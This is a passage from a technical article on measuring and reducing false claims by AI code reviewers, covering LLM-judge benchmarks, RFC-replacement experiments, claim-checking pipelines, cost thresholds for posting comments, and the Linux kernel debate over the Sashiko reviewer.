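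The published recall of 0.85 can't be for the 32 ungrounded comments alone, since catching 27 of them gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The published figures may be averages of two sets of scores, one for finding ungrounded comments and one for finding grounded ones. All three averages would fit if the judge caught 25 ungrounded comments and wrongly flagged 8 grounded ones. In that case, it missed 7 of the 32, and about a quarter of the comments it flagged were grounded.

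### What developers thought of the judge's choices

The judge's verdicts match developers' opinions much less closely. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues collected 557 comments that developers had voted on, and 370 (66%) had a thumbs-up. Of the comments the judge passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the prompt and model. Passing comments at random would have given about 66%.

The judge also flagged many comments that developers liked. With tree of thoughts and Gemini 3, it passed only 65% of the comments with a thumbs-up. The published rates imply that it flagged about 198 comments in total. Developers had liked about 129 of those (65%), a share only slightly lower than for the comments it passed.

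The votes give little support to using the judge as a filter for comments that developers would want to see. But they don't show that the judge was wrong about what the diff supported. Developers may vote for a comment because it is polite or useful, and a false comment such as the one on sizeof() could easily get a thumbs-up.

### Why the diff can't settle library claims

A diff contains almost no information about how library functions work, so a judge that strictly follows the rule must reject even true claims about them, such as "sizeof() is an alias of count()".

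A less strict judge can make the opposite mistake. Consider this constructed comment:

> This loop calls sizeof() on every pass, and sizeof() is slower than count().

If the diff contains such a loop, the judge can cite a real line that supports the first half of the sentence. It may then pass the whole comment, although the line doesn't support the second half.

In one of Tantithamthavorn and colleagues' examples, the information needed to check the comment is in the changed code. A change to a Java program logs the length of a request header. The comment recommends isPresent(), a method of Java's Optional type, because it assumes that getHeader() returns an Optional. The judge correctly rejected the comment because the new code calls length() on the result of getHeader(), and an Optional has no length() method.

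The diff shows the call to length() but doesn't show that Optional has no such method. The judge got that fact from its training, and it happened to be right. A judge that had learned the myth about sizeof() would use it in the same way, so it could approve a comment that repeats the myth.

### Evidence with gaps

The obvious improvement is to give the judge the library's documentation, since documentation helps models write correct code. But documentation can be out of date or incomplete, and a judge may trust it too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. A new RFC often replaces an older one.

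They took 48 such replacements and wrote answers that cited the old document after its replacement had come out. The judges had to notice the mistake using the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but the summaries didn't state that one document had replaced the other. When the judges also saw a line from a correct record of replacements, each caught at least 47 of the 48 mistakes.

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 mistakes each judge caught.

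| Judge | No record | Record with gaps: "in force" | Worded as "no replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini found 23 of the mistakes from the documents themselves, but only one when the record contradicted the documents. The judges missed most of the mistakes even with the wording "no replacement recorded", which was literally true. All four judges again did worse when the researchers deleted a different selection of replacements.

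Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for all of them except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 documents that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced, the same number as with no record. It had flagged none of them when given the incomplete record without a warning. The warning seems to have made the judge ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

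The PHP manual's list of aliases has the same kind of gap. It omits the deprecation of is_integer() in PHP 8.6, so a judge given only this list could easily reject a true comment about it. Test results can have gaps too, which is probably one reason showing reviewers the results of a few ordinary examples helped so little in Farrag's experiment.

### Asking a question that the evidence can answer

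These results suggest giving the judge one claim at a time, with a source for the right version, and letting it answer that the source doesn't cover the claim. For the comment on sizeof(), the question could look like this:

> Claim: in PHP 8.4, sizeof() and count() are separate functions. Does the attached manual entry support this claim, contradict it, or not cover it? Quote the words that decide it. The entry may be incomplete.

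The manual doesn't discuss speed, so the question asks whether the functions are separate. If they aren't, the speed claim fails too.

The third answer, "not cover it", lets the model distinguish a claim the source contradicts from one it doesn't mention. *HalluJudge* rejects the comment in both cases. But some models may rarely use an extra option. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 mistakes, and no other judge reported one for more than three.

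The quotation is the most useful part of the answer, because the programmer can check it against the manual in a few seconds. If the quoted words aren't in the manual, or aren't relevant to the claim, the model's verdict is no better than a guess.

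## Building the checks into an automated reviewer

Most checks on a review comment are lookups, short commands or tests, so a program can run them before anybody reads the comment. Nobody seems to have tested a reviewer that runs all of these checks, but there is evidence about several of its parts.

### From draft to posted comment

Such a reviewer could work in five steps:

1. A model drafts comments as usual.
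2. A model splits each draft into claims, labels each one as a code, library, speed or defect claim, and notes which ones the advice depends on.
3. A program sends each claim to its oracle.
4. Fixed rules decide whether to drop the comment, soften it or post it.
5. The reviewer posts what is left, with the quoted documentation, command output or failing test attached.

| Stage | What it needs | How it can fail |
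|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The diff, related files and the project's library versions | The model misses a bug, and no later stage looks for it |
| Splitting | The draft comment | The model leaves out a claim, or rewords a false claim so that it becomes true |
| Checking a library claim | The lock file, documentation for those versions and an installed copy | The program checks the wrong version, or treats a gap in the documentation as an answer |
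| Checking a speed claim | The source code, and sometimes a quiet machine for timing | Noise looks like a difference |
| Checking a defect claim | The requirement, a failing input and a sandbox | The expected result is wrong, or the program tests the fix and not the original code |
| Deciding | The results, including "not covered" and "out of time" | An unchecked claim counts as a true one |

Knowing the version number isn't always enough. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) describe 44 Python modules, most of them replacements for popular libraries, that they wrote with help from language models. They tested the modules against the original libraries, each pinned to an exact version. Some modules had the same name as the library they replaced, so the tests had to control which copy Python loaded. An automated reviewer could have the same problem with a project that contains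 its own `yaml.py`, because `import yaml` may load that file instead of the library.

The sandbox is an isolated environment where code can't reach passwords, private files or the company's network. It matters because a pull request may come from a stranger, and testing a defect claim means running that stranger's code. But isolation can also make tests fail, for example when a test needs a database that the sandbox doesn't have. The program must not report these failures as bugs.

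Each check also needs a time limit. Ding and Stevens limited the time for each test and the number of repair attempts. When the attempts ran out, their system stopped and kept the partial results for a person to examine. A reviewer can save time by running the quickest check first, such as reading the source code before timing anything.

In the same project, Ding and Stevens had a model write tests from the specification in a separate session, without seeing the code, so that the tests would not repeat misunderstandings built into the code. Similarly, the session that works out the expected result for a claimed bug should see the requirement and the input but not the review comment.

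### Drop, soften or post

The decision can follow three rules:

| Result of the checks | Action |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports every claim that the advice depends on | Post the comment with the evidence |
| The evidence contradicts one of those claims | Drop the advice, but keep any other claim that is useful by itself |
| The evidence doesn't cover a claim, or time runs out | Drop the comment, or ask a question if the possible harm is serious |

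Consider the earlier comment on a PHP loop, which made false claims about deprecation and speed and a true one about null. The advice to use count() goes, but whether null can reach the loop is still unknown, so the reviewer could post this:

> On PHP 8.4.16, `sizeof(null)` throws a TypeError. The old foreach loop gave a warning and continued. Can $items be null here?

The reader now gets one useful question instead of a mixture of true and false claims. But softening should be rare, because a question still takes time to answer. If the documentation contradicts a claim, adding "possibly" leaves the comment false.

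Attaching the evidence can also stop people from rejecting true comments. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, written by Google engineers, describes a warning from a static analysis tool, which looks for problems in code without running it. The warning flagged extra arguments to a function that resembled `printf` but accepted only the `%s` placeholder. About once a week, somebody reported that the warning was wrong, but it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team changed the message to state that the function accepts only `%s`.

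Existing AI reviewers have some of the necessary parts, such as CodeRabbit's documentation search and Atlassian's HalluJudge. But a model that can search may not look up each claim before posting it, so the lookup should be a separate stage.

### Catching more and inventing more

An automated reviewer can catch more real bugs by reporting more possible bugs, but more of its reports may be wrong. OpenAI found this trade-off with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024. Critiques that caught more real bugs also tended to include more invented ones, so the researchers built a search method that let them adjust the balance between the two.

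*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) measured a similar trade-off. It took 174 known bugs in Python projects and traced each one to the pull request that had introduced it. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini reviewed those pull requests, either in one pass or with further passes in which the model reread the diff and its own review to look for bugs it had missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the comments into those that found the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, which included trivial or irrelevant comments as well as false ones.

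| | GPT-5.2, one pass | GPT-5.2, with reflection | GPT-5 mini, one pass | GPT-5 mini, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found (recall) | 27.0% | 32.8% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Useful comments | 83.6% | 66.1% | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Useful comments for each noise comment (signal-to-noise ratio) | 5.11 | 1.95 | 2.89 | 0.91 |

Going by the percentages, GPT-5.2 found 57 bugs with reflection, up from 47 without it. If the researchers applied their formulas as written, its noise comments rose from about 216 to about 379, or roughly 16 more for each additional bug. Its useful comments fell from about 1,100 to about 740.

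But in the same team's November paper, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reflection improved both measures for all four models tested. GPT-5.2 went from finding 28.9% of the known bugs to 33.0%, although this gain wasn't statistically significant. Its share of useful comments rose from 86.2% to 89.8%.

The reason for the reversal isn't clear. The November figures are averages from three judges, but the change of judges doesn't explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged both times, rated 89.5% of GPT-5.2's comments with reflection as useful in November, compared with 66.1% in March.

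Neither study gives a reliable rate of false comments. In November, GPT-5.4 rated 95.5% of GPT-5 mini's single-pass comments as useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 36.6% of the same comments that way. The instructions reserved "noise" for comments that were really annoying or unhelpful, so a false but plausible comment, such as "sizeof() is slower than count(); use count()", could easily pass as a valid suggestion. People also found the sorting difficult. When three expert developers labelled 60 comments, each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

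A model reviewing a change to Django warned that some of the new syntax requires Python 2.7 or later, and an expert labelled the comment as noise. The claim is true, but it matters only if the project supports an older version. With pinned versions, the reviewer could have checked which versions the project supported and dropped the comment.

The reflective passes in November were also a poor substitute for checking. The models couldn't run code or look anything up, and their instructions included "When in doubt, KEEP the issue." It makes more sense to use extra passes to look for more possible bugs, then separate checks to remove the false ones.

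A reviewer that posts fewer comments isn't necessarily more accurate. AACR-Bench (Zhang et al.) compares models given only the change and its description with the same models working as agents. It measures precision and recall by matches with its approved list.

| | Comments per patch | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, change only | 1.72 | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agent | 0.09 | 39.9% | 10.1% |
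| GPT-5.2, change only | 2.35 | 7.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 0.11 | 9.9% | 3.0% |

Both agents posted about 95% fewer comments. Claude's precision rose more than fourfold, but GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of its recall and its precision rose by only three percentage points.

### Tying comments to a specification

Ding and Stevens reduced the number of comments in another way. Before a model wrote any code, the developer wrote a specification of what the module should do, which errors it should report and what it should leave out. The specification was then frozen. Reviewers had to connect each finding to a clause of the specification or a code quality problem, and could not suggest different behaviour. If they thought the specification was wrong, they had to raise that with the developer.

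| | Without a frozen specification | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per module | 19–34 | 4–5 |
| Findings per module that blocked approval | 7 | 0–1 |
| Change in compatibility with the original library after review | −5.5 percentage points | 0 |
| Concerns raised about the specification | Not applicable | 0 |

Reviewers without the specification suggested changes that sometimes improved the project's own test results but made the module behave less like the library it was meant to replace. Review no longer reduced compatibility once reviewers had the specification.

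The figures come from trial runs on matched modules. Ding and Stevens don't report how many of the missing findings were true, so some reports of real bugs may have disappeared along with the unwanted suggestions. The project's specifications also had gaps, despite the zero in the last row. For 33 of 40 modules, separate human-written tests expected names that the specification had never specified. Reviewers may not have used their option to question the specification.

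A specification describes what the project's code should do, so it can't be used to check whether sizeof() is slower than count(). But the same rule works for library and speed claims if the reviewer must instead cite a documentation entry, source code or a measurement. The comment on sizeof() would fail because there is nothing to cite.

### When a comment is worth posting

Some claims will remain uncertain after every affordable check. Suppose that a true comment saves B minutes, a false one costs C minutes, and p is the chance that the comment is true. Posting saves time on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives this rule:

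```
post if p > C / (B + C)
```

If a true comment saves 20 minutes and a false one wastes 4, posting a comment saves time on average when the probability p that it is true is above 4/24, or one in six. Posting saves an average of 8 minutes (10 − 2) when p is 50% and wastes an average of 1.6 minutes (2 − 3.6) when p is 10%.

The threshold depends heavily on the comment. These figures are also invented, but they show the range.

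| Comment | Saves if true | Costs if false | Post if the chance of truth is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary comment | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 17% |
| A warning about a serious bug | 300 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.3% |
| A suggestion for a tiny gain in speed | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 80% |
| An ordinary comment whose fix could break the code | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 33% |

The last row assumes that readers follow one false comment in ten and then spend an hour undoing the change, which adds 6 minutes to the average time lost per false comment. The row above it is the most relevant to library and speed claims. A comment recommending `{}` over `dict()` saves almost nothing even when it is true, so it needs strong evidence to be worth reading.

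The rule so far treats each comment separately, but readers who see false comments may also learn to ignore true ones. Suppose each false comment makes readers ignore k later true comments. Each ignored comment loses 20 minutes, so the total time lost to a false comment becomes 4 + 20k minutes.

| True comments ignored for each false one (k) | Cost of a false comment | Post if the chance of truth is above |
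|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 17% |
| 0.5 | 14 minutes | 41% |
| 1 | 24 minutes | 55% |
| 2 | 44 minutes | 69% |

Here is how that changes the decision for 100 draft comments with different chances of being true.

| Drafts | Chance of truth | True / false | Time saved if k = 0 | Time saved if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 36 / 4 | 704 minutes | 664 minutes |
| 30 | 50% | 15 / 15 | 240 minutes | 90 minutes |
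| 30 | 20% | 6 / 24 | 24 minutes | −216 minutes |

If false comments only take up reading time, the team should post all 100. But if every two false comments cause readers to ignore one true comment, posting the last 30 makes the team worse off.

The model's stated confidence is usually too high to use as p. A better estimate is to take similar claims from the team's own records that had the same check results, and use the share that turned out to be true.

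### What a false alarm costs

Makers of older analysis tools set much stricter limits than one in six. According to the Google article, which describes practice in January 2018, checks that stop a program from compiling should produce no "effective false positives", and the limit for checks that appear during code review was 10%. Google had reason to be strict because it had earlier withdrawn automatic comments from the FindBugs tool, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in it.

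An effective false positive is a warning that developers don't act on, whether or not it is true. A true warning that a developer misunderstood and ignored would count, but the false comment on sizeof() would not if a developer replaced sizeof() with count() for readability. Google's definition measures whether developers find a tool worthwhile, so a tool could meet the 10% limit while making many false claims about speed.

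The makers of Coverity, a commercial analysis tool, aimed for fewer than 20% false positives and considered more than 30% a serious problem. They also warned that users may reject a tool if its first few reports are wrong. A programmer called pm215 summarised their advice in a discussion under *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN.

These limits apply to the average across all posted comments, while the posting rule applies to each comment separately. In the example of 100 drafts, 43% of posted comments are false if the reviewer posts everything, 27% if it posts the first two groups, and 10% if it posts only the first. The strictest choice saves the most time only if each false comment makes readers ignore more than 0.8 true ones.

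The April 2026 LWN discussion was about Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the Linux kernel. According to a summary of LWN's article *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management code, had proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, and other maintainers objected.

Morton's evidence was a count of emails in which he had passed on Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases, authors had agreed that changes were needed, and in two they had said that none were. One reply was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes (2026), another maintainer, answered on the kernel's mailing list that the count showed only how often a review contained at least one correct comment. In his experience, about half of Sashiko's individual comments were valid.

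Morton's count and Stoakes's estimate could both be right. If a review contains five comments and each has an independent 50% chance of being valid, there is a 97% chance that at least one is. Morton's count helps judge whether a review is worth opening, and Stoakes's estimate how much work it creates. Stoakes also worried that a new contributor might keep rewriting a change to satisfy invented problems, and that running the reviewer again would produce new ones. He recommended that maintainers use Sashiko as a tool without making authors answer every point.

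In the LWN discussion, pm215 called false positives from an automated tool "pure loss", whereas answering a mistaken human reviewer at least teaches the reviewer something. pbonzini replied that a false report can reveal that the code needs an explanatory comment, and khim argued that most of the reports concern code tricky enough to justify one. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, found that rejecting false reports was often a useful way to learn, but could see why someone short of time would disagree.

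False alarms about library functions and speed seem to have little or no value. A false alarm about a defect may plausibly be a sign of confusing code, but that argument is much weaker for library and speed claims. A false claim that sizeof() is slow doesn't show that the surrounding code is hard to understand, and a code comment explaining PHP's aliases would only add clutter.

Convincing false comments may do more harm than wasting the time it takes to reject them. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a reviewer could catch half of the existing bugs and still make the code worse if its false comments led developers to introduce more. One user replied that Sashiko's firm bug reports were rarely wrong, and that its less certain comments were of lower quality.

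Tso (2026) reported in May that the developers of ext4, a Linux file system, had tried sending Sashiko's reviews only to each change's author and the maintainer. They found the rate of false positives low enough to start copying the reviews to their whole mailing list. A small trial like this limits the loss of trust if the first comments are bad.

### What a team should record

To find out how often its own reviewer makes false claims about libraries and speed, a team can record every claim, including those the reviewer drops. The limits above don't measure that rate.

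| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The claim's exact words and its kind | Library and speed claims need separate rates |
| The function, library and version | A claim can be true for one version and false for another |
| The model, prompt and effort setting | Changing any of them can change the rate |
| The evidence and the result of the check | Somebody can repeat the check later |
| Whether the reviewer dropped, softened or posted it | The checks may be removing true claims |
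| What the developer did, and how long it took | These times can replace the invented 20 and 4 minutes |
| The verdict of a later check by a person | This shows whether the claim was true |

The developer's reaction can't replace the last row, as the complaints about Google's placeholder warning show. The team should instead choose claims at random, including ones that nobody answered, and have someone who hasn't seen the developer's reaction check them against the documentation, the source code or a measurement.

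If 12 of 100 randomly chosen library claims are false, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. If 48 of 400 are false, the range narrows to about 9% to 16%. Speed claims may be too rare for a large sample. If a team checks 30 of them and finds no false ones, the true error rate for speed claims could still be as high as about 10%.

A separate sample of dropped claims shows how many true ones the checks are removing. The team can also run the reviewer on changes that experts have confirmed to be correct. Sashiko's announcement, quoted in a reply on the kernel mailing list, included a request for a collection of such changes to help measure false positives. Somebody should examine each complaint about a "correct" change, because many such complaints in Farrag's audit were justified.
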